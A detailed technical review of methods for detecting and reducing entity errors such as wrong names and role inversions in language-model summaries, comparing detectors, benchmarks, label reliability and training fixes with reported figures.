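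They also acknowledge that many errors lie in the relation between real entities. For example, "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez" contains no invented name but would be wrong if Lopez sued Weiss. The labelling instructions required an entity to be right in its context, and the process sometimes marked a longer phrase when no single name was at fault. The training data could therefore include such role inversions, but the results don't show whether the probes can detect them.

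### Attention to the source

Other detectors do use labels based on a source. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured how much a model attends to its source compared with its own output. For each attention head, they averaged the attention weights on the source tokens and, separately, those on the tokens written so far:

lookback ratio = A(source) / [A(source) + A(output)]

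Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios, one per head. A simple classifier takes each head's average ratio over a stretch of text and predicts whether that text is hallucinated. GPT-4o labelled the training examples by comparing Llama's summaries and answers with the source passages, and its labels matched human judgments 97% of the time in a check of 70 summaries.

The table gives the AUC on summaries. Chuang and colleagues had trained the first two detectors on question answering.

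| Detector | Stretches already separated into right and wrong | Windows of eight tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Probe on hidden states, layer 28 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Entailment model from Vectara | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The second column is closer to real use, where nobody has marked the suspicious passages in advance. Training on summaries instead raised the windowed result to 0.85 for Lookback Lens and 0.95 for the hidden-state probe. So the probe was better on the task it was trained on but worse on a new one.

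The lookback ratio has a weakness with short names. *LEMON* (2026), which presents a newer detector based on attention maps, notes that the ratio uses attention weights from the position before each token. These weights are therefore fixed before the model chooses the token. If "Weiss" and "Braun" are single tokens, both get exactly the same ratios, and only the ratios for later tokens can differ.

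A model can also attend closely to the source and still write something the source doesn't support. For example, it may copy both names from a report but swap them, writing "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez" when Lopez sued Weiss. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical notes, uses a similar attention score but adds an entailment check for this reason.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to separate the use of the source from the use of parametric knowledge. Their method computes two scores for each token t:

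- The external context score E takes the source tokens that an attention head attends to most, and measures how similar their vectors are to the vector of the token being written.
- The parametric knowledge score P measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's predicted next word. These networks are the other main part of each transformer layer, and researchers believe that they store much of a model's factual knowledge.

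The hallucination score rises with P and falls with E, summed over the layers l and heads h that best predicted hallucinations:

score(t) = Σₗ α · Pₗ(t) − Σₗ,ₕ β · Eₗ,ₕ(t)

Sun and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries, answers and reports on structured data in which people marked content that the source contradicted or did not support. For Llama 2 7B, the better of the method's two versions had an AUC of 0.75. RAGAS, which uses only the text, scored 0.73, so access to the model's internals added little here. On a second dataset the gap was larger, with 0.79 for the method and 0.66 for RAGAS. *SEReDeEP* (2025) later combined the method with semantic entropy.

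They found that in most hallucinations, the model had attended to the relevant part of the source but lost the information during later processing. This complicates the case for Lookback Lens, because a detector that measures only attention would miss such cases.

### Signs that another model can find

A probe on one model can also check text written by another. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models, then tested it while that model read the other models' answers. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. The reading model has no access to the writing model's internal uncertainty, so the probes must rely largely on something that any capable model computes when it reads the text.

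Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that an outside model, even a smaller one, could match or beat the generating model at detecting where a hallucination begins. This would make it possible to monitor a closed model by running an open one over its output.

Finding the exact token where an error begins is hard, however. In answers that Mistral 7B based on RAGTruth passages, only 57 of 11,914 tokens began an error. The best detector that used Mistral's own hidden states found about 12 of those 57, and 59% of its warnings were wrong.

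*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) uses a separate model instead of the generating model. It hides each phrase of the output in turn and tries to recover it from the source. If the summary says "Karl Braun", nothing in the court report should match the hidden surname well, and the method marks the surname as suspect when the model's confidence is low.

### When the model is sure of the wrong name

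Uncertainty measures are least useful when a model confidently overrides its source. Suppose Llama 4 Scout had given 1620 a probability of 0.99 when it corrected the date of the Battle of White Mountain. Perplexity would be 1.01, and ten continuations would probably all contain 1620, giving a semantic entropy of 0. A probe trained on web-checked labels would probably also accept the date, because it is correct.

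Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. On RAGTruth, perplexity had an AUC of 0.51 for Llama 2 7B, no better than guessing, although it reached 0.62 for Llama 3 8B. Their parametric knowledge score is aimed at this kind of error, since it measures how strongly stored knowledge changes the prediction rather than how sure the model is. But they did not report separate results for overridden names, so how many it catches is unknown.

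## How well do the detectors hold up when they are tested?

To test a detector, researchers run it on texts whose errors they already know and count how often its verdicts are right. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) classifies these errors by origin as natural, semi-natural or synthetic. Natural errors are those a model makes in ordinary use and that are found afterwards. Semi-natural errors are also made by a model, but researchers make them more likely, for example by withholding a document the model needs. Synthetic errors are planted in a text by a program, a person or another model.

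When researchers plant synthetic errors in a text, they know what is wrong, so they can measure entity errors separately from other kinds. Natural errors are closer to those found in actual use, but someone has to find and label them. Belikova and Rykov warn that good results on synthetic errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones.

### Planting one, two or three errors

*GO FIGURE* took 500 human-written summaries from each of three collections, two of news articles and one of conversations, and planted up to three errors in each summary. To create an intrinsic entity error, a program replaced a name with another of the same type from the same article. To create an extrinsic one, it could take the new name from any article in the collection. A good detector's average score should fall with each added error.

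The table gives average scores for entity errors in XSum summaries. FEQA and SummaQA compare answers to questions, and BERTScore compares word vectors. The last column shows the correlation between a detector's scores and the number of errors that people found in 250 real summaries by a fine-tuned T5 model. A useful detector should have a strongly negative correlation.

| Detector | No planted errors | One | Two | Three | Correlation on real summaries |
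|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | 27.87 | 23.20 | 20.05 | 15.81 | 0.04 |
| SummaQA (F1) | 4.48 | 3.80 | 3.40 | 3.13 | −0.12 |
| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.53 | 83.36 | 83.21 | −0.17 |
| ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.49 | 10.40 | 10.33 | 0.07 |

All four detectors have near-perfect correlations on the planted errors (−0.99 or −1.00), but each correlation comes from just three averages, and averaging over 500 summaries removes nearly all the variation between them. The correlations on real summaries compare individual summaries, which is much harder. So the difference between planted and real errors doesn't fully explain the drop in the last column. Still, FEQA had the steepest fall on planted errors and no useful correlation on real ones.

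*GO FIGURE* pools its results for all entity errors, so they don't show whether a wrong name taken from the article is harder to catch than one from outside it.

### Pairs that differ in one error

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) did separate the two. Crowd workers made a small edit to a reference summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article so that it contained one new error, which produced 889 minimal pairs. The workers were told which type of error to add for 693 of the pairs and could choose the type for the other 196.

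Ma and colleagues report two measures. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the faulty summary scores lower than the original. The AUC compares each faulty summary with all the originals, not just its own. Random guessing gives 50% on both. These are the results for 128 intrinsic and 115 extrinsic entity errors inserted on instruction.

| Detector | Consistency, intrinsic | Consistency, extrinsic | AUC, intrinsic | AUC, extrinsic |
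|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 93.0% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 63.5% |
| CoCo | 91.4% | 96.5% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| QAFactEval | 91.4% | 90.4% | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| DAE | 88.3% | 93.9% | 70.1% | 67.7% |
| BERTScore | 80.5% | 88.7% | 56.3% | 56.8% |
| BLEURT | 76.6% | 90.4% | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| ROUGE-2 | 65.6% | 86.1% | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| FactCC | 61.7% | 59.1% | 62.9% | 57.0% |
| BLEU | 60.9% | 87.0% | 50.6% | 50.8% |

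BARTScore, the probability that a BART model assigns to a summary given the article, was almost always higher for the original summary than for the faulty one, but its AUC was only about 64%. This can happen because scores depend on the article and the wording as well as on errors. For example, if the original and faulty summaries of one article score 0.80 and 0.75, and those of another score 0.60 and 0.55, consistency is 100%, but no threshold separates the faulty summaries from the originals, and the AUC is 75%. AUC is the relevant measure for an editor who has a single summary to check.

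The word-overlap scores, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, detected extrinsic errors much better than intrinsic ones, as expected. The difference was small for QAFactEval and for DAE, which checks each grammatical link in a sentence.

In this test, an entity error is any wrong subject or object, so changing an elevator shaft to a staircase counts. The original summaries may already contain errors. These don't affect consistency much, because both summaries in a pair contain them, but they can lower the AUC.

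Most detectors did worse on intrinsic entity errors when workers could choose their own errors. DAE's consistency fell from 88% to 64% and FactCC's from 62% to 39%, though only 28 pairs are of this type. In one article, Claire Nugent likes to come home and switch on an old record player. A worker told to plant an extrinsic entity error renamed her Tim Horton, and 11 of the 12 detectors scored that version lower. A worker with a free choice replaced the record player with a black and white TV, which suits the article's 1960s theme, and only four detectors scored that version lower.

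### Errors that summarisers made themselves

Tang and colleagues pooled nine datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and used it to test detectors on natural errors. They grouped the summaries by the age of the system that generated them. The table shows the detectors' balanced accuracy on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

| Detector | Oldest systems | Early transformers | BART, PEGASUS and T5 |
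|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| ChatGPT, simple prompt | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

QAFactEval was the best of these detectors on summaries from the oldest systems and second worst on those from the newest. The oldest systems produced about 70% of the test summaries in this collection, and their mistakes were obvious ones, such as repetition. A single overall score would mostly have measured how well a detector finds errors that summarisers no longer made.

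The ranking also depended on how Tang and colleagues set the threshold between "faithful" and "unfaithful". For the table, they chose a separate threshold for each dataset. When they used one threshold for all the summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5, SummaC-Conv dropped from 70% to 61%, while QuestEval rose from 64% to 70% and ranked first. The margins of error were three to four points. The single-threshold results are more realistic, because someone checking summaries from a new source has no labelled examples for choosing a threshold.

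The error type closest to an entity error is a wrong noun phrase. The table shows what share of the summaries with this kind of error each detector caught.

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail, intrinsic | CNN and Daily Mail, extrinsic | XSum, intrinsic | XSum, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 63% | 76% | 54% | 65% |
| QAFactEval | 56% | 79% | 67% | 55% |
| QuestEval | 63% | 72% | 33% | 41% |
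| ChatGPT, simple prompt | 56% | 63% | 83% | 74% |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, all the detectors caught extrinsic errors more easily. On XSum, QAFactEval and ChatGPT did better on intrinsic errors. ChatGPT's catch rates on XSum were high, but its balanced accuracy there was only 60% to 69%, so it must also have flagged roughly half of the faithful summaries. Around 90% of the faulty summaries in this comparison came from the two older groups of systems, and the ChatGPT results date from 2023.

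### Why scores on FaithBench are low

FaithBench, published in 2025, uses cases on which leading detectors disagreed, so those detectors are bound to score low on it. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on whether a summary is faithful, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such cases is 50%, however good they are. For example, if two detectors are each right on 90% of all summaries and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of summaries, and each is right on half of those.

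Tamber and colleagues' best judge reached 68.8% on FaithBench without annotated examples. This score is useful for comparing judges on difficult cases, but it does not show how often a judge errs on ordinary summaries, which are mostly easier. FaithBench's designers also used some detectors to select the test cases, which makes the test harder for those detectors than for later ones, so comparisons between old and new detectors favour the new.

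### Novels of 100,000 tokens

*LongNovel* (2026) tests detectors on summaries of stretches of 29 Chinese novels and chapters of English ones, all far longer than a news article. The summaries are roughly 900 to 1,500 words long. Some of the faulty ones contain errors that a model made unprompted, and others are human summaries that a model rewrote to add errors of up to three types deliberately.

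Entity hallucination, one of eight types, includes role inversion, wrong names and wrong pronouns. In one example from *Sense and Sensibility*, Elinor becomes attached to Robert Ferrars instead of Edward. In another, the unnamed narrator of a Chinese novel kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years, but the summary attributes this to Su Qin, who first appears much later. To catch this error, a detector has to distinguish the narrator from Su Qin.

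The table shows the results at 100,000 tokens, with the balanced accuracy at 16,000 tokens for comparison. The 100,000-token test has 50 faulty and 50 faithful summaries, and the 16,000-token test has 100 of each.

| Detector | Faulty summaries caught | Faithful summaries accepted | Balanced accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Balanced accuracy at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 82% | 84% | 0.83 | 0.75–0.90 | 0.79 |
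| GPT-5.2-chat | 78% | 70% | 0.74 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 98% | 0.68 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 0.67 | 0.58–0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 78% | 0.48 | Not reported | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0% | 62% | 0.31 | Not reported | 0.50 |

The intervals for DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5.2-chat overlap, so the test doesn't firmly establish which is better. *LongNovel* describes a general decline with length, but DeepSeek-v4-flash shows none. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same balanced accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 rarely raises a false alarm and misses most faulty summaries, while Claude catches about two thirds of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags about a third of the faithful ones.

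MiniCheck's 0.31 is below the 0.50 that a detector would score by accepting every summary. Scores can fall that low because *LongNovel* counts an output without a valid score as wrong. MiniCheck-7B also has a limit of 32,000 tokens, according to a separate study by Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, so the 100,000-token test far exceeded what it was designed for. The limit doesn't fully explain its poor results, because at 16,000 tokens it accepted 98% of the faithful summaries and caught just 2% of the faulty ones.

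The results contain little information about entity errors in particular. *LongNovel* plots catch rates by error type but gives exact figures for only a few, including 83% for wrong numbers and 36% for events in the wrong order, both for GPT-5.2-chat. It also doesn't separate role inversions from other entity errors. One published failure resembles a binding error by the detector. In the source, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion, and another commander has taken 70,000 elsewhere. The summary gives the emperor 70,000, and DeepSeek-v4-flash gave that summary full marks.

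Small changes in procedure had large effects. Claude's balanced accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell from 0.68 to 0.40 when the summary came before the novel in the prompt instead of after it. *LongNovel* also tested a method that split each summary into short pieces, checked each piece against the most relevant part of the novel, and rejected the whole summary if any piece failed. With this method, DeepSeek-V3 caught 92% of the faulty summaries at 100,000 tokens but accepted only 8% of the faithful ones. If a detector wrongly fails 5% of pieces, a faithful summary of 40 pieces would pass only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

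### When the wording changes and the meaning does not

A detector should give the same score to two summaries that mean the same thing. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite human-written summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers in seven ways intended to preserve their meaning. They scored the originals and the rewrites with six detectors. These are the average scores for the court judgments.

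| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Simplified | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Paraphrasing alone cut the scores of AlignScore, SummaC-Conv and BARTScore by more than a quarter. If an editor set a threshold using summaries in one style, these detectors could reject faithful summaries in another.

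The "negated" rewrites in the last column were meant to be logically equivalent to the originals, as when "expensive" becomes "not inexpensive", but many of them seem to be wrong. In one, a statement that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics became a statement that they do not. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other kind of rewrite. No human checked the negated sentences. Mujahid and colleagues interpret the falling scores as a weakness of the detectors, but the halved scores from MiniCheck and UniEval may be correct. In that case, the detectors to worry about are those whose scores barely changed, such as AlignScore, which went from 0.18 to 0.20 on the science fiction stories.

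A detector's score also depends on how much of the source text it is given. For each summary sentence, Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the most similar sentences from the source, with or without their neighbours. On the unaltered summaries of court judgments, AlignScore's average score was 0.36 with the retrieved sentences alone, 0.52 with one neighbour on each side and 0.64 with two.

None of the seven rewrites deliberately changes a name, so the study measures false alarms better than missed entity errors.

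### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Goyal and Durrett argue that the detectors don't hold up when tested. They classified the errors in 100 BART summaries of XSum articles and in 50 summaries that ten models generated from CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then classified the errors in two kinds of synthetic data. One kind used FactCC's method of swapping names, numbers and pronouns. The other used a paraphrasing model's tenth-best output, on the theory that lower-ranked outputs contain more realistic errors.

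Neither kind of synthetic data matched the errors in real summaries. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, most errors misrepresented events, often because a model had compressed or merged sentences. One summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. Every name in the summary appears in the article, and swapping names would not produce this mistake. FactCC's method created errors about events almost entirely by changing pronouns. Goyal and Durrett report that detectors trained on either kind of synthetic data did poorly on real errors. However, a detector trained on human labels for XSum didn't transfer to CNN and Daily Mail articles either.

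Tam and colleagues had similar results with BLOOM, whose plain probabilities revealed far more FactCC-style swaps than natural errors. *BUMP* is a partial counterexample, because its planted errors were harder to detect than natural ones. Most AUCs were between 50% and 70% on its planted errors, compared with 70% to 84% on a set of real summaries from the same news collection. Planted errors can evidently be too easy or too hard to detect, depending on whether a program picks a random name or a person picks something plausible.

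The argument for using planted errors is that training on them improves detectors. *LongNovel* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on model-written summaries alone, and then on the full training set, which also includes planted errors.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Model-written summaries only | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
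| Full training set | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The gain is large, but it doesn't show that the detector got better at finding real errors, because the test also contains planted errors made in the same way as those in the training data. At 16,000 tokens, 48 of the 100 faulty summaries seem to contain planted errors. The fully trained Qwen3-8B caught about 57 of the 100. It could have caught all 48 planted errors and only 9 of the 52 natural ones, or all 52 natural ones and only 5 planted ones. Separate scores for the two groups would show how many of each it caught. The full training set is also larger, and the extra data alone may have helped.

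*HalluPeer* (2026) offers better evidence that such training can transfer. Its detectors were trained on errors that a model had planted in scientific peer reviews for one conference. People then checked 1,161 genuine reviews from another conference and found 20 real errors by reviewers. One detector, based on Qwen3-32B, caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews. With only 20 cases, its true catch rate could be as low as about 83%. The detectors did nearly as well when a different model had planted the errors, so they were not simply picking up patterns specific to one model. The real errors were made by people and were of every type, so the result may not hold for wrong names in summaries.

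On this evidence, planted errors are useful for exposing weak detectors, and a model can learn something from them. But a detector's score on them poorly predicts how many real errors it will catch. *GO FIGURE* similarly recommends planted errors for finding detectors that fail, but still describes human-annotated summaries as necessary.

### Are the human labels right?

If a test's labels are wrong, a correct verdict can count as a mistake. Suppose 10% of the labels in a balanced test are wrong at random. A perfect detector would score 90%, and one that is really right 80% of the time would score 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

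There are good reasons to doubt the human labels that detectors are tested against. In the datasets that make up AggreFact, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.34 to 0.81 on the kappa scale. Where two datasets had given the same summary opposite labels, Tang and colleagues used their own judgement to decide which was right. In *GO FIGURE*, three annotators reached 0.32 on a similar scale for 30 summaries, and a single annotator then labelled the rest. Unreliable labels may therefore explain some of the weak correlations on real summaries. Audits have also found mistakes in the labels, including a review by Wang and colleagues of cases where human annotators had disagreed with GPT-4.

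Annotators can agree closely when the question is narrow. In the dataset by Cao and colleagues, annotators judged one entity at a time, and their agreement was 0.81. In *LongNovel*, two annotators checked 204 test summaries and reached 0.90 on whether a summary was faulty and 0.95 on entity errors. But they saw each faulty summary next to a faithful one, which makes errors much easier to spot. Language models had also supplied the initial labels for the model-written summaries, which humans then revised. If the revision missed any of the models' mistakes, detectors that make the same mistakes would be scored as correct.

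Annotators agree even less on exactly where an error is. In "Maria Lopez sued Karl Braun", one might mark "Braun", another "Karl Braun" and a third "sued Karl Braun". Belikova and Rykov took 154 texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated passages, and scored each annotator against the majority view of the others, as if that annotator were a detector. The annotators averaged 0.29 out of 1 when only identical boundaries counted, and 0.65 when partial overlap also counted. A detector that scores 0.65 with partial overlap counted may therefore be doing as well as a person.

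Belikova and Rykov propose a more forgiving measure that accepts any mark lying entirely inside the annotated passage. They also tested its obvious loophole, which is that marking a single character in each passage earns a perfect score.

The labels are probably good enough to separate DeepSeek-v4-flash from Qwen3-8B, whose balanced accuracies differ by 35 points. A difference of three or four points between two detectors could easily come from errors in the labels.

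### One flag in six

As with the LoRA probe's warnings, most flags from a good detector can be false alarms if few summaries are faulty. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the share of summaries that are faulty (p), the share of those that the detector catches (s) and the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags (f):

precision = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose 5% of summaries are faulty, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, close to the best results in *LongNovel*. Out of 1,000 summaries:

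| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Faithful | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flags, about one in six, are correct. If half the summaries in a test were faulty, 80% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The detector may still be worth using. An editor who reads only the flagged summaries has 230 to check instead of 1,000 and finds 40 of the 50 faulty ones. Of the summaries without a flag, 1.3% are faulty, compared with 5% of all the summaries. But a program that automatically rejected or "corrected" everything flagged would reject or change 190 faithful summaries to catch 40 faulty ones.

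The peer reviews in *HalluPeer* are a real case with an even lower error rate. If each of the 20 errors was in a different review, the detector that found them all also flagged about 252 sound reviews, so about one flag in 14 was correct.

Lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision much more than catching the remaining errors does. If the detector in the table caught every faulty summary but still flagged 20% of the faithful ones, its precision would rise only from 17% to 21%. At its original catch rate, it would have to flag no more than about 4% of faithful summaries for half of its flags to be correct.

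## Can training or decoding make a model keep its entities straight?

Since most of a detector's flags can be false alarms, preventing errors would be better than detecting them. Researchers have tried to reduce errors by changing the training data, the training objective or how the model picks each word, and by correcting names in the finished text. These methods clearly reduce the number of generated names that do not appear in the source. There is almost no evidence on whether they also prevent role inversions, such as "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez" when Lopez sued Weiss.

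Most of the methods date from 2021 to 2024, and the experiments used BART (roughly 400 million parameters) and PEGASUS (roughly 570 million). Current models are many times bigger and usually summarise on instruction, without fine-tuning on reference summaries. The older results therefore show what a mechanism can do, but they don't measure how much a current model would gain from it.

### Cleaning the reference summaries

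Many reference summaries in XSum name people and places that the article never mentions, and models trained on them learn to do the same. Nan and colleagues deleted every reference sentence that contained a name missing from the article. XSum summaries have only one sentence, so this removed whole training pairs and left 135,155 of the original 203,540. The CNN and Daily Mail data lost only 321 of its 287,112 pairs, because its summaries have several sentences and usually kept at least one.

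The table shows the results for BART on XSum, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Names with a match in the source | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 93.6% | 37.2 |
| Filtered data | 98.2% | 36.9 |
| Filtered data, plus a task of marking important names in the article | 98.2% | 36.9 |
| Filtered data, with important names written before the summary | 99.0% | 35.5 |

Filtering cut the share of unmatched names from 6.4% to 1.8% and barely changed ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference. Writing the names first cut the share further, to 1.0%, but lowered ROUGE-L by another 1.4 points.

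A filtered model can also avoid wrong names by leaving names out. The filtered BART wrote that the desire to drink coffee may be encoded in our DNA, instead of making the unsupported comparison with coffee drinkers in the UK. For an interview with a footballer, the original model introduced "Wales midfielder Becky Lawrence", a name not in the article. The filtered model wrote in the first person about "a great few weeks for me as a player-manager", so a reader can't tell who is speaking.

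### Writing a list of names first

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, developed the idea of writing the names first. They trained PEGASUS to begin with an entity chain, an ordered list of the names, dates and numbers that the summary will use. For a document d, a chain c and a summary s:

P(c, s | d) = P(c | d) × P(s | c, d)

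A chain for the court report might be "Maria Lopez, Karl Weiss, Oslo". The training chains come from the reference summaries, so a model trained on references with unsupported names will plan unsupported names too. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that planning alone does not make a summary faithful. Its advantage is that a program can edit the chain. Their "drop-prompt" method deletes everything in the chain that the article doesn't contain, and the model then writes its summary from the shortened chain.

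The table covers the harder XSum articles, those whose reference summaries contain unsupported entities. Entity precision is the share of a summary's entities that appear in the article. People rated summaries of 50 articles for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Method | Entity precision | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of XSum | No chain | 36% | 3.15 |
| All of XSum | Chain | 36% | 3.31 |
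| All of XSum | Edited chain | 75% | 3.53 |
| Filtered | No chain | 50% | 3.37 |
| Filtered | Chain | 49% | 3.55 |
| Filtered | Edited chain | 83% | 3.85 |

Filtering the training data and editing the chain worked best together. The filter was stricter than Nan and colleagues', partly because it also covered dates and numbers, and it kept only 62,700 training pairs. Even with an edited chain, 17% of the entities had no match, because nothing forces the model to follow the chain.

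Ordinary PEGASUS already had an entity precision of 80% on the easier articles, whose references contain only supported entities. Nan and colleagues tested only on such articles, so their results may be better than they would be on XSum as a whole. When the model was trained on all of XSum, editing the chains raised precision on the easier articles from 75% to 94% but did not measurably improve faithfulness. The human rating fell from 4.13 to 4.09, and none of the differences in human ratings on these articles was statistically significant.

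In one example, an article reported that the football club Walsall had signed a defender called Leahy. His first name is Luke, but different versions of the model produced Paddy, Liam, Declan and Conor. These are all common Irish names, which suggests that the models based the first name on the surname. After the program deleted "Liam" and the length of the contract from one chain, the new summary gave only his surname but added that he had joined on a free transfer. Another version's summary described the fee as undisclosed. At least one of these details must be wrong, and neither involves a name that the program could have deleted.

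### Training against wrong names

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only summaries to imitate. *CLIFF* also shows it faulty ones and trains it to represent the two differently. The good summaries for an article are the reference and a copy translated into German and back. For two good summaries i and j, the loss is:

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(hᵢ, hₖ) / τ) ]

h is the model's vector for a summary, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant set to 1. The sum covers every other summary of the article, good or faulty. The loss is low when the good summaries are similar to each other and different from the faulty ones. Training adds this loss, with equal weight, to the ordinary loss on the reference.

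A program creates some of the faulty summaries by replacing a name with another of the same type from the article. In one, it changes the place where an owl was found from Flintshire to Bettisfield. Others are summaries in which the model gave a low probability to the start of a name or number.

Three people compared summaries by BART trained on these low-confidence examples with summaries by ordinary BART, using 100 articles from each collection.

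| Collection and quality | CLIFF better | Tie | CLIFF worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, faithfulness | 31.3% | 61.7% | 7.0% |
| XSum, informativeness | 8.7% | 78.3% | 13.0% |
| CNN and Daily Mail, faithfulness | 20.0% | 77.7% | 2.3% |
| CNN and Daily Mail, informativeness | 15.7% | 75.7% | 8.7% |

The judges did not see the version trained on synthetic swaps. On XSum, that version scored 33.30 on QuestEval, the question-answering metric, compared with 33.35 for the low-confidence version and 33.09 for ordinary BART. By this measure, training on swaps helped nearly as much as training on the model's own mistakes, although both gains were tiny.

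How a model learns from the swaps also matters. An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of every token in a faulty summary. If only "Braun" is wrong in "Maria Lopez sued Karl Braun", it still penalises "Maria Lopez sued Karl". On CNN and Daily Mail articles, unlikelihood training with synthetic swaps lowered BART's QuestEval score from 50.94 to 49.77, while CLIFF with the same kind of swaps scored 51.05.

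### Changing a name in both texts

None of these methods directly addresses models that rely on their parametric knowledge over the article. In *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, Song, Park and colleagues (2024) created training pairs in which that knowledge is wrong. They picked names that the pretrained model was very likely to produce and replaced them in both the article and the reference summary. If both texts about the lawsuit said "Lima" instead of "Oslo", the model would have to learn to write "Lima".

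To measure the effect, they compared the probability of the original name, given the original article, with that of the new name, given the altered article:

gap = P(original name | original article) − P(new name | altered article)

A gap of 0 means the model writes the new name as readily as the old one. These are results for PEGASUS on XSum. QuestEval measures faithfulness to the unaltered articles.

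| Training | Gap | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.734 | 32.94 |
| Filtered data | 0.681 | 33.49 |
| CLIFF | 0.727 | 33.27 |
| CLIFF plus altered pairs | 0.132 | 33.26 |

The altered pairs, which numbered a tenth of the original training set, nearly closed the gap without affecting faithfulness to ordinary articles. CLIFF alone hardly changed the gap. A model can therefore become more faithful in general and still override its source when the source conflicts with what it learned in training.

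The test favours the new method because Song and colleagues built the test and training pairs in the same way. BART's gap was 0.24 when it was trained on replacements that a pretrained model scored as fairly plausible and tested on implausible ones, compared with 0.08 when the training and test replacements were of the same kind. A gap of 0.24 is still a large improvement over ordinary training.

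In one test article, police in the Turkish town of Kars arrest a Canadian woman for insulting the president. Song and colleagues replaced "Turkey" with "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland, but left the references to Kars and President Erdogan unchanged. The model trained on altered pairs produced a summary that placed the arrest in Portballintrae, which is implausible but matches the altered article. Every other method they tried produced a summary that still mentioned Turkey.

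### Restricting the choice of names

Other methods limit which names a model can write. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a summariser that can copy a whole name from the source at once. This should prevent hybrid names such as "Nigel Goldsmith", which a model can produce when it copies or generates one word at a time. Across four datasets, entity-level consistency rose by an average of 2.28 points, while the score for including important names fell by only 0.06.

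Placeholders are a stricter method, in which a program replaces each name in the source with a label such as PERSON-1, the model summarises the labelled text, and the program restores the names. Constrained search doesn't change the source but blocks any name that isn't on an approved list. Both can rule out "Karl Braun" completely. But a strict list would also block "Norway" in a summary of a lawsuit in Oslo, and a label hides information the model might need, such as which of two people is a well-known judge.

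### Replacing suspect names afterwards

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, corrected summaries after a model had written them:

1. A program looks for names and numbers in the summary that do not appear in the source.
2. It makes alternative versions by inserting source entities of the same type.
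3. A classifier scores the original and the alternatives, and the program keeps the best.

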